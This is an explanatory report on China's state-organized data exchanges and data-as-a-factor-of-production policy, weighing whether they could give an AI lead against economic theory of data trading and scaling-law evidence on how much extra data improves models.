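# State-Organized Data Markets and International AI Competition

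## State-organized data markets and the claim that they give an AI lead

A data market is any arrangement through which organizations sell, license or swap data. Most of this trade is private: a bank pays a credit bureau for repayment histories, or a newspaper licenses its archive to a software company. In a state-organized data market, the government takes part in the trade. It may own the trading venue, license chosen firms to sell public records, or decide which data can leave the country. China has gone furthest in organizing data markets. Since 2020, its government has officially classed data as a factor of production, an input used to make goods and services, alongside land, labor, capital and technology.

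The policy began as economic reform. It has since become part of the argument about AI because developers train AI models on data, so a government that brings more data to its own developers might gain a lead over other countries.

### Exchanges, factor-of-production policy and localization

Sellers in such a market usually offer data products, which can be datasets, interfaces that answer queries, reports or scoring services. A data exchange lists these products, checks that they comply with the law, and records or settles the sales. Chinese exchanges are usually state-owned. The first opened in the southwestern city of Guiyang in 2015.

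*The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, describes how the exchanges work. A buyer has to register, typically as a company with a designated legal representative. The exchange can put either side in touch with outside firms that clean and package data, review legal compliance or estimate what a dataset is worth. The exchanges are meant to let buyers see what is available and get sellers to compete on price. Companies can also trade directly, off-exchange. If they then file the sale with an exchange, it becomes a registered transaction, and official figures count it as on-exchange.

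A factor-of-production policy gives data some of the legal and financial standing that land or machinery has. The government defines rights in data, writes accounting rules for it and encourages banks to lend against it. Since January 2024, for example, Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets, initially valued at what it cost to produce. American and international accounting rules treat the cost of generating data in-house as an expense, so the data never appears as an asset.

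Data localization is a legal duty to store or process data inside a country, or a restriction on sending it abroad. China's rules are based on the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two 2021 laws, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Next Web's *The next satisfactory standard for data governance may not come from Brussels* describes three main routes for sending regulated data abroad: a government security assessment, a standard contract, or a certificate. The route depends on the sender and on the type and amount of data. In the argument for an AI lead, exchanges move data toward domestic developers and localization keeps it away from foreign ones. The two can conflict, however, because strict security rules make Chinese firms nervous about trading data at home.

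### China's policy from 2019 to 2024

China's 13th Five-Year Plan described data as a "basic strategic resource" in 2016. The CCP Central Committee added data to the official list of factors of production in its Fourth Plenum *Decision* (2019), the product of a major meeting of the Chinese Communist Party's leadership. In the relevant passage, on pay, the Committee wanted the market to judge what labor, capital, land, knowledge, technology, management and data each contribute, and to reward each accordingly.

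In April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline that extended market reform from land, labor and capital to technology and data. According to *Market-based Reform of Production Factors in China* (2022), China had freed its markets for goods and services faster than its markets for inputs since the late 1970s, and so used those inputs inefficiently. Xinhua's official summary of the guideline, *China unveils guideline on improving market-based allocation of production factors* (2020), lists agriculture, industry, transport, education and urban management as places to use data, but does not mention AI.

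Little data trading followed at first. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing on the stock market in 2020 and kept China's technology companies under pressure for about three years. In the Commission staff's reading, Beijing made room for data sales only after it had the legal power to oversee sellers.

On December 2, 2022, the CCP Central Committee and State Council issued the *Opinions on Constructing a Basic System for Data*, which analysts call the "Data Twenty Articles". It separates the rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products, but leaves open who owns the data. A hospital might hold patient records while an analytics company has the right to process them and another firm sells the resulting service. The leadership wanted trade both on and off exchanges, with strict control over the number of venues. It preferred selling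 the results of analyzing public records to selling the records themselves, so that data would be "available but not visible". It supported data flows across borders, subject to national security reviews and to export controls on some data. One stated purpose was to build "new national competitive advantages", although none of the twenty articles deals with training AI models.

The government then created the National Data Administration, whose tasks include building data infrastructure and coordinating how organizations share and use data. DigiChina's *Translation: Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023) covers the March 2023 proposal to place it under the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The administration opened on October 25, 2023, according to Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration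 of China kept responsibility for security reviews of data exports.

The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), co-signed by sixteen other state bodies, made training AI models an explicit aim. The multiplication sign refers to the multiplier effect planners expect from combining data with other inputs. The plan covers 2024 to 2026 and is organized by sector. For scientific research, the planners want high-quality text collections and datasets to support the training of large AI models. Their headline targets for the end of 2026 were more than 300 exemplary applications, data industry growth above 20 percent a year, and a doubling of data trades. Officials had identified 760 applications by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). These targets measure activity,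 so a ministry could meet all of them without any AI model improving.

A further plan, dated September 21, 2024, set 2030 as the date for a comprehensive system to manage public data as a "strategic resource", Sylvie Zhuang reported in the South China Morning Post.

### How the European Union and the United States differ

The EU has no state exchange, and its best-known data law, the General Data Protection Regulation, protects privacy. For sharing between organizations, it relies on data spaces, which are shared technical and contractual rules for exchanging data without pooling it in one place. For example, a car maker and its suppliers each keep their records on their own servers, describe them in a common format and give one another access on agreed terms. Public authorities help to write the rules, and the participants decide what to share. The EU has also legislated to give people more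 control over the data their connected devices produce, but The Next Web points out that this does not create a marketplace. China builds data spaces too, so it differs from the EU mainly in having state exchanges.

The United States leaves data trading to private companies and has neither a federal exchange nor a counterpart to the National Data Administration. The federal government does give away a lot of data. Its open data site offered 363,521 datasets in August 2026, while Chinese local and provincial governments had published 478,205 by 2025, according to the USCC brief. These counts don't measure the datasets' size or quality, and the brief also reports that 85 percent of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete in 2023. According to *What does China’s newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China and global data governance?*, the release of EU and US data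 strategies pushed Beijing to develop its own.

### The claim and the Commission's case for it

People who say that these policies will give China an AI lead seldom spell out the whole argument. It has four links:

1. The state organizes trade in data that would otherwise not take place.
2. As a result, more usable data reaches AI developers.
3. Models trained on that data improve.
4. Rivals cannot catch up.

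All four have to hold for the claim to be true. If the first has a 70 percent chance of holding, and each later one has a 70 percent chance given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of the whole claim is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

The Commission's staff made the fullest case for this claim in their August 2026 brief. They argue that leading AI developers have largely used up the open web, so public text now gives no one much advantage. In their view, the scarce data is now industrial and operational records, paywalled databases, and sensor readings that never reach the internet. Developers can't scrape this data and have to get it from its owners. The staff contend that China's exchanges, accounting rules and industrial data programs target this kind of data.

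China's factories are central to the argument. As companies install more robots, the machines produce data that their owners can package and sell to others, who use it to improve their own robots. State-funded centers where people train robots have opened in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Hubei, and the e-commerce company JD has launched an exchange for robotics data. An earlier USCC paper, *Two Loops* (2026), gives a reason such a lead might last. China releases many AI models openly and cheaply, which helps them spread through factories and logistics networks. Data from their use might then build up into advantages that American models "cannot easily replicate", even if the American models still score higher on benchmarks.

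Mike Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair, made a similar point in an interview reported by the Shanghai news site Guancha (2026), crediting China with five years of progress in combining, labeling and refining data and getting it quickly to those who need it. Meredith Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, cited analysts who see Chinese-language data as a "more winnable" contest for Beijing while the US restricts its access to advanced chips. They also said the scarcity and quality of that data remain problems.

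The staff's conclusion is more cautious than some of the coverage. The headline of Laurie Chen (2026), *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage*, states the advantage as a fact, but the article's opening sentence says only that the policy "could potentially" produce one. The brief is staff research, and its disclaimer notes that the commissioners do not necessarily endorse it. It has good evidence on how institutions were built but little on AI. Most of the successes it reports are in services. In Wuhan, for example, a system combining public traffic data helped improve drug deliveries and warehouse management. The brief contains no measurements showing that an AI model improved after training on data from an exchange.

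### The sceptics' case

The same brief contains some of the best evidence for doubting the claim. The staff found that exchanges had not solved the problem of trust, that many listed datasets were duplicates or of poor quality, and that most data in China still changed hands through direct agreements. The large technology companies are reluctant to share their data because they see it as a competitive advantage. Some of the market activity may also have little to do with demand for data. Companies have put data on their balance sheets partly to make their finances look stronger. In June 2026 China stopped approving new securities backed by data assets, in part because local government financing companies were using them to get around debt limits.

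Better Chinese models could also have a cause other than the data market. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It adds that American firms help supply the training data. A strong Chinese model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the data market works. The report does not contradict the Commission's staff, who are mostly concerned with industrial data and with what may happen next.

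Distillation also weakens the case for a lasting lead. If Chinese developers can extract capabilities from American models that are available only as a service, American developers should be able to do the same to Chinese models, many of which are free to download. *Two Loops* would reply that the advantage lies in a continuing stream of factory data, which a rival does not get by downloading a model. Whether a lead lasts therefore depends largely on how much of the value of private data passes into a model's outputs, where others can copy it, and how much stays with whoever keeps collecting the data.

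Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the claim:

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state organizes trade that would otherwise not take place | Economic theory, trading statistics, field studies of exchanges, market records from the EU and US | Exchanges mostly register sales that firms would have made anyway |
| More usable data reaches developers | Field studies, laws on training data, econometric studies of government data | Buyers are mainly banks and public agencies, or the law lets foreign developers use as much |
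| Models improve | Training experiments, econometric studies of firms | Extra data adds little compared with computing power or better methods |
| Rivals cannot catch up | Laws on data export, observed model performance | Rivals without the data match the results soon afterwards |

The claim matters only if a data market gives a country a durable edge, meaning a lead in AI capability that rivals cannot close within a year or two by buying, copying or generating substitute data. A rival might buy similar records from its own companies, copy the leading model by distillation, or generate data artificially, for instance by simulating a robot's movements. Shorter leads do not count because AI developers often overtake one another within months, and a lead that short could have almost any cause. An edge can be limited to one field. For example, China might pull ahead in factory robots while its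 general-purpose models stay level with American ones or behind them. Cheaper logistics or better public services would be real gains from a data market, but not an edge in this sense.

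## Economic theory: why data is hard to sell and what an exchange can fix

A state exchange adds to the supply of data only if something stops owners and buyers from trading without it. Economists have studied such obstacles since at least the 1960s, when they asked why inventions are hard to sell, and much of their reasoning applies to data. An exchange with legal authority can reduce some of these obstacles but can do little about others, and state ownership can create a new one.

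### Nonrivalry and the gains from wider use

Data is nonrival, meaning one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Two hospitals can train software on the same scans, even though they can't use the same scanner at the same moment. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) uses a model of an economy to work out the consequences. In the model, a firm's output is Y = D^η × L, where L is its labor, D is the data it can use, and η measures how strongly output depends on data. Every sale generates some data, so a firm that can use other firms' data learns from their sales as well as its own.

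Jones and Tonetti set η, the exponent on data, at 0.06, based on a rough guess about how much of the economy data accounts for. Doubling a firm's data then raises its output by about 4 percent, because 2^0.06 is 1.04. But sharing can multiply a firm's data by much more than two. With a thousand times the data, the firm would produce about 50 percent more with the same workforce. Training experiments can separately measure how much extra data improves a real AI model.

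Firms that own data sell little of it because they fear helping their competitors. In the main simulation, a firm that sold all its data would expect a rival to replace it in about five years. Firms therefore sell only 13 percent of their data, although 56 percent would be best for society after accounting for the loss of privacy. If consumers own the data, they sell 49 percent, since they gain from each sale and don't mind if one firm displaces another. Welfare is 93 percent of the best possible level when firms own the data and more than 99 percent when consumers do. If the government bans data sales, it falls to 40 percent.

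These figures illustrate the argument and are not estimates for a real economy. Jones and Tonetti also assume away most of the obstacles to trade. The model in *consumers should own their data* has an intermediary that buys data from its owners and resells it, and new intermediaries can enter at no cost. The results therefore describe what trade would be worth if it worked smoothly.

An exchange does not make firms less afraid of their competitors, but a government can order companies it owns to share data with one another. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such sharing could give Chinese firms a productivity advantage in data-intensive products. They add that ideas eventually spread between countries, whereas owners can encrypt data and control it tightly. This gives some theoretical support for a national lead, but that lead would depend on the state's power over its own companies and would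 not require a market.

### Buyers cannot judge data without seeing it

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described the best-known obstacle to selling data, which is that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Suppose a firm offers a list of factories that are about to replace their machines. A toolmaker can't tell whether the list is accurate without reading it, and after reading it can start calling the factories. Free samples only partly help. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of data markets and related topics, points out that a sample of data is useful in itself, whereas learning that a used car runs well is no use to someone who doesn't buy it.

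Arrow expected buyers to fall back on the average value of similar information. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how owners of better data then refuse to sell at an average price and leave the market, which lowers the average and drives out more owners, until only worthless data is on sale. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car.

Inspecting a dataset doesn't establish whether its sale is legal, either. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that a buyer can study a dataset closely and still not know whether the people in it gave valid consent or whether someone else holds the copyright.

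Of the obstacles to selling data, legal doubt is the one a state exchange is best placed to reduce. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) found that the outside firms working with many Chinese exchanges review legal compliance and certify buyers and sellers. A certificate from a state body should reassure buyers, since the same state enforces the law. But a legal check does not show whether the data will improve a developer's model.

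To let buyers judge data before they buy it, an exchange needs a way for them to use the data without seeing it, which is what China's leaders meant by data that is "available but not visible". *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) sets out one method. The buyer supplies test data, a program trains a model on the seller's data and measures the model's accuracy on the test data, and the buyer learns only the score. A seller can cheat by submitting a clean version for the test and delivering a noisier one, so the exchange must also make sure the buyer receives the data that was tested.

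Special hardware can go further. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models an inventor and an investor whose AI agents bargain inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that outsiders can't read or alter. The invention stays sealed unless the two sides agree on a price. In the model, this can remove Arrow's problem completely, and for inventions too valuable for the hardware to protect fully, revealing part of the idea still works better than revealing nothing. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) adds that the hardware and the program must themselves be secure. Chinese exchanges could adopt such tools, but so could anyone else. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) presents a protocol that lets an AI agent rank documents it can't read and pays the seller only for valid delivery, with no central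 intermediary.

### Copying and resale

Buyers can also copy data and resell it. Arrow observed that any one purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly, because reproducing information costs almost nothing. The law gives owners limited protection. Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas write in *Markets for data* that copyright usually covers how a database is arranged, not the records in it. A buyer can reorder the records or publish statistics based on them, and the original owner may be unable to prove where the data came from.

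Buyers also have reason to worry that the seller will sell the same data to others, which makes it less valuable to each of them. *Data sales and data dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) models a company that has a monopoly over a dataset but can't credibly promise to stop selling copies. Suppose an investor can use satellite pictures of parking lots to predict a retailer's sales, and would earn $100,000 as the only one with the pictures but $10,000 if ten investors had them. An investor who expects the seller to find nine more buyers won't pay more than $10,000. A contract that bans further sales is hard to enforce, because the seller can rename the dataset, combine some columns or add a little noise.

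Subscriptions reduce this problem because customers who pay every month can leave if the data loses its value. Liu and colleagues looked at more than 3,000 products on Datarade, a large online data marketplace. Over 80 percent were available by subscription and 64 percent as a one-time purchase, with many available both ways.

A state exchange can write standard contracts that forbid resale and keep a register of how many copies a seller has sold, but the register would only cover sales made through the exchange. Koutroumpis and colleagues see the same weakness in blockchain ledgers, which record trades automatically, because the parties can take the data off the ledger and deal privately. Selling answers to queries protects the owner better. But AI developers usually need the whole dataset to train a model, so the safest ways of selling data suit them poorly unless they can train on sealed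 hardware.

### Value that depends on the buyer

The same dataset can be worthless to one buyer and essential to another. He and Arcesati give the example of train journey records, which may be useless for training a military targeting system but crucial to a company that makes railway equipment. A dataset's value also depends on what data the buyer already has. A developer with ten million pictures of Shanghai streets gains little from another million, but might gain a lot from a million pictures of Harbin in the snow.

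Data is hard to price partly because what a dataset adds to a model depends on the rest of the training data, which developers often keep secret. Grain was once hard to trade as well, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, until official grades and standard contracts ended the constant disputes about quality. Grading works for wheat because any mill can use wheat of a given grade. An exchange can also grade the features of data that matter to every buyer, such as its format, age and completeness, but it can't grade what a dataset would add to a particular model. A state exchange can therefore make data easier to find and compare, but data will still be hard to price.

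### Data about one person that reveals others

Markets can also trade too much personal data, because a record about one person often reveals something about others, as a genetic test does about the patient's siblings. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a platform and two nearly identical users. The platform values information about each user at 1. User 1 values privacy at only one-half and is willing to sell. The platform can then guess nearly everything about User 2, who has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But User 2's data also reveals User 1, so User 1 can't charge much either. The platform ends up with both users' data at a price near zero.

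If User 2 values privacy at 3, the platform gains 2 and the users together lose 3.5, so closing the market would leave the three better off overall. The low price doesn't show that people don't care about privacy.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a remedy in which everyone gives their data to a mediator. The mediator removes from the sellers' data whatever would help predict people who refused to sell, and passes on the rest. In the model, this scheme never leaves society worse off than the ordinary market or no market. It works only if everyone fully trusts the mediator, who must also hold data about the people who refused.

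An exchange's usual compliance checks do not achieve this. Removing names helps hide the people in a dataset but does not protect others who resemble them. Without such a remedy, an exchange that makes personal data easier to trade makes the harm worse. It may also add little to the supply, because large platforms already collect personal data cheaply in return for free services.

### Why bilateral contracts beat open marketplaces

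Koutroumpis and colleagues asked in 2020 why nobody had built an "eBay for data". They compared four kinds of market by how easily traders find each other, what each deal costs, and how well the market protects traders from cheating. When one seller negotiates with one buyer, partners are hard to find and each deal is expensive, but the two sides can write detailed contracts, audit each other and threaten not to renew. One company can also sell to many customers on standard terms, as stock exchanges do with price data, or collect data from many users, as Google does through its traffic app Waze. These last two arrangements grow easily but give data owners less control.

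Open marketplaces with many sellers and many buyers should in principle be the most efficient, yet Koutroumpis and colleagues found no lasting legal example. Microsoft's Azure DataMarket closed in 2017 after seven years of poor results. The only marketplaces that thrived were on the dark web, where thieves sell stolen records. Datarade's catalog has since attracted thousands of listings, although Liu and colleagues counted products on offer, not completed sales.

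In their view, an open marketplace can't grow without much better proof of where data came from and how buyers may use it. A government can supply some of that proof by licensing members, checking their documents and punishing fraud. But companies may not want the government, which owns most Chinese exchanges, to know what data they have. He and Arcesati note that Ant Group and the ride-hailing company Didi reportedly resisted government requests for consumer data. Those requests did not come from exchanges, so the resistance is only indirect evidence of how companies would treat one.

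An industry can also solve the problem itself. British insurers pool records of fraudulent claims in a register run by a nonprofit body that they control. Only members can join, and they have to contribute their own data to see the rest.

### Two hospitals and a developer

A made-up example shows how these obstacles combine. A developer wants to train software to spot skin cancer and needs pictures from two hospitals. One good archive is worth only $2 million to the developer because it contains too few rare cancers, but two good archives are worth $10 million together. Each hospital would have to spend $1 million preparing its records and expects to lose another $2 million if others copy them, so neither will sell for less than $3 million. One archive is therefore not worth buying, but buying both would create $4 million of value, because the hospitals would accept $6 million for the pair.

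The developer can't inspect the archives and knows only that half of hospital archives are good and half are useless. The chance that both are good is one in four and the chance that exactly one is good is one in two, so the pair is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = $3.5 million on average. The developer can therefore offer up to $1.75 million per hospital. A hospital with good records refuses that offer, while one with useless records loses nothing from copying and would accept anything over $1 million. The developer realizes that only useless archives are for sale at $1.75 million, so it offers nothing.

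Now suppose an intermediary inspects the records and charges $500,000 per archive if a sale goes through. The result depends on how far the hospitals trust it:

| Situation, with two good archives | Most the developer would pay | Least the hospitals and intermediary would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can vouch for the records | $3.5 million | $6 million | No sale |
| A trusted intermediary certifies them | $10 million | $7 million | Sale |
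| It also lets the developer train without copying, which halves the expected loss from copying | $10 million | $5 million | Sale |
| It only certifies them, and each hospital expects to lose $2 million if the state gets its records | $10 million | $11 million | No sale |

In the last case, training without copying would reduce the total to $9 million and save the sale, but only if the hospitals believed that the state couldn't open the sealed hardware.

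Bargaining with one hospital at a time can also make the developer overpay. Once the developer has paid the first hospital $3 million, the second archive adds $8 million of value, and its owner could demand nearly all of that. The developer would then have spent almost $11 million on data worth $10 million. A contract that takes effect only if both hospitals sign avoids this and needs no exchange. Such a contract would be much harder to arrange with two hundred hospitals, so an exchange that bargains for all of them could be more useful there.

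### Three predictions

If this reasoning is right, most trade should stay off the exchanges. Firms that know each other can solve many of these problems by contract, and some will register a sale only after making it. Fu and Zheng (2025), in *Why Have “On-Exchange” Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?*, add that firms often transfer data as a minor part of a larger business deal, which leaves no separate sale for an exchange to handle.

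The products that sell on exchanges are likely to be standardized. A company credit check is easy to describe, useful to many buyers and hard to resell for long because it goes out of date. Large collections of raw industrial records have none of these advantages, although they are the data that the Commission's staff expect to help Chinese AI.

Most sellers are likely to be government bodies and state-owned companies, which worry less about competitors, have less to fear from state access, and will often list data because officials tell them to. But Arrow's argument suggests that it would be better to give public records away than to sell them, because existing information costs almost nothing to copy and a fee keeps out some people who could have used it.

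Official statistics and field studies of the exchanges can be used to test all three predictions. Many state sellers would be weak evidence for the theory, because officials who have to meet trading targets would produce the same pattern. A better test is whether private companies use the exchanges to sell raw datasets to strangers, which the theory predicts will be rare.

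## Training experiments: how much more data improves a model

Even if an exchange persuaded hospitals and factories to sell their records, a country would gain an AI lead only if training on those records made models noticeably better. Jones and Tonetti had to guess how strongly an economy's output depends on data, but AI developers can measure how much more data improves a model by training many models on different amounts of data and comparing their errors.

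### How a scaling law works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a short piece of text, about 0.8 of an English word on average. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to answer questions and solve problems.

The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this number over many tokens, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 15 percent would have a loss of about 1.9.

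A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size and the amount of training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models had from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

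Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model or dataset, since text is partly unpredictable. The A term shrinks as the model grows, while extra data can reduce only the B term.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colored dots in a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is:

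L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

It implies that a developer with a fixed computing budget does best with about 20 training tokens per parameter.

### What doubling ten trillion tokens gains

For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens of text, or 20 tokens per parameter, the data term of the loss is 2085.43 / (10^13)^0.3658, or 0.0366. Doubling the text to twenty trillion tokens lowers this term to 0.0284 and the total loss from about 1.895 to 1.887, a drop of 0.4 percent. The model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from 15.0 to 15.2 percent.

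The same calculation for other starting points shows how quickly the returns shrink:

| Tokens before doubling | Data term before | Data term after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 0.153 | 0.044 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.019 |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 100 trillion | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Even an unlimited supply of similar text would lower the loss of the 500-billion-parameter model by only 0.037.

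OpenAI's models give a rough sense of scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement of 0.008 equals four or five months of progress at the slower rate and less than three weeks at the faster one. The comparison is loose because OpenAI tests its models on its own code, not on web text.

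The figure of 0.008 is uncertain. Hoffmann's original parameters give 0.015 for the same doubling, and the experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, a twentieth of ten trillion. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula to four published sets of experiments and extended it to 300 times the largest computing budget tested. Fits that matched the data equally well gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. The advice on balancing model size against data is better supported, and a re-analysis in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it.

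The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful, whatever their quality or subject, and covers only pretraining. It predicts average loss, which a large gain in one field may barely change. Suppose 1 percent of the test text is medical, and a set of clinical records cuts the loss on that part by 0.5, a very large improvement. The overall loss would fall by only 0.005, less than the gain from doubling the whole corpus. The formula is therefore a good guide to the value of additional general text but not of specialist records.

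### How much public text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the web held about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. They used the size of Google's index to estimate a raw stock of about 510 trillion tokens (plausibly 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They judged that only 10 to 40 percent of this text was good enough for training, then allowed for models reading the same text several times.

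The largest training sets in 2024 held around ten trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach about 330 trillion in 2028, which is why Villalobos and colleagues chose that year as the most likely date of the shortage. They expected it a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than usual, which makes the models cheaper to run.

They estimated that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of private text, more than the usable public web. Adding all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. They also expected this text to be of lower quality, legally risky and scattered among rival companies. A state could make it less scattered by ordering companies to share, but one country's platforms hold only part of the total.

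The forecast period began in 2026, but pretraining has not stalled. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster that year than in any of the previous three. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commentator gw (2026) guesses from public information that the drop came from repaired pretraining problems, two years of accumulated research and more computing power. This explanation does not require a new stock of data.

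New human text has become scarcer, however. Monthly questions on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, fell from more than 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). AI companies have also sought text that never reached the web, ordering between 1,000 and one million used books at a time, and booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*.

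Chinese text is scarcer still, making up 1.3 percent of web content according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), an article on Beijing's plan to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share held for tokens, the indexed web would contain about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which perhaps one or two trillion would be usable. Doubling a corpus of one trillion tokens improves a model more than twice as much as doubling one of ten trillion. This comparison overstates the benefit, since a Chinese model also learns from other languages, but it suggests that new Chinese text is worth more than new English text.

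### Websites that block AI crawlers

Owners are also withdrawing text already online. A website can post a file called robots.txt that asks automated programs, known as crawlers, to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies of these files to track 14,000 web domains behind three public training sets from 2016 to April 2024. Sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler held about 1 percent of the tokens in the three sets in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained domains, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45 percent.

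The blocks affect some developers more than others. In one training set, the largest domains blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of their tokens and Meta's from 4.1 percent. Lesser-known developers could therefore reach more text than OpenAI while obeying the same robots.txt files. Crawlers can also ignore these files, which are requests and not legal barriers.

Recent evidence suggests that some surveys undercount the websites that have withdrawn from AI training. Many surveys take their lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that respects robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler tend to drop off the lists. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) checked Slovak sites against the national registry. Of the sites on the Common Crawl list, 2.94 percent opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78 percent of those missing from it. These figures count sites, most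 of them small, so they are not comparable with the token shares in *Consent in Crisis*.

Two things limit how much text developers lose when sites block crawlers. Blocking a crawler does not remove pages that it has already copied. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found 353,000 robots.txt files naming Common Crawl's crawler among sites whose material was already in a dataset built from Common Crawl's archive. The researchers suspect that the owners objected after the copying. Owners also have a reason not to block crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), more than a third of the crawler requests that analysts could classify come from programs that serve several purposes at once, so a site that blocks training may also disappear from search results.

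So far, losing the text of sites that opt out of crawling has done little harm to models' general ability. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without the text of sites that had opted out by January 2025, and found that they were almost equal in general knowledge. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the web has changed since, so this is good evidence about the 2025 opt-outs but weaker evidence about future ones. Future blocks will mostly deprive developers of fresh text, which old archives cannot supply.

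### Better filtering of the same web

Developers have gained much more by choosing text well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public model designs and public training sets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Newer training sets cut the computing power needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold.

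Twelve times the computing power would normally be used to train a model about 3.5 times larger on 3.5 times as much text. By this measure, six years of improvements in data helped about as much as almost two doublings of both model size and training text. However, Patel and Han used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per model. GPT-4 is estimated to have used around five million times as many, and the gain from filtering may be different at that scale.

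Villalobos and colleagues had judged the gains from selecting data to be modest, citing a study in which discarding the weaker text helped less than tripling the dataset. This conflicts less than it seems to with Patel and Han's 12-fold gain, which includes broader collection and cleaner extraction of text from web pages as well as filtering. In both cases, the useful work happens after someone has obtained the data. An exchange that lists many duplicated or incomplete datasets adds little, and China's policy of promoting "high-quality datasets", which developers can use directly for training, makes more sense than a target for trading volume.

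### Text that models generate

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. The potential supply is large. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which Villalobos and colleagues compared to the total amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl.

Villalobos and colleagues found mixed results in the research on synthetic data they reviewed. Models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the damage. Synthetic data worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, trained only on synthetic examples. Villalobos and colleagues called their own arguments about synthetic data mostly qualitative, and they wrote in 2024, before the newest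 generations of models. Their review therefore shows which fields suit synthetic data, but not how much a trillion generated tokens would improve a model in 2026.

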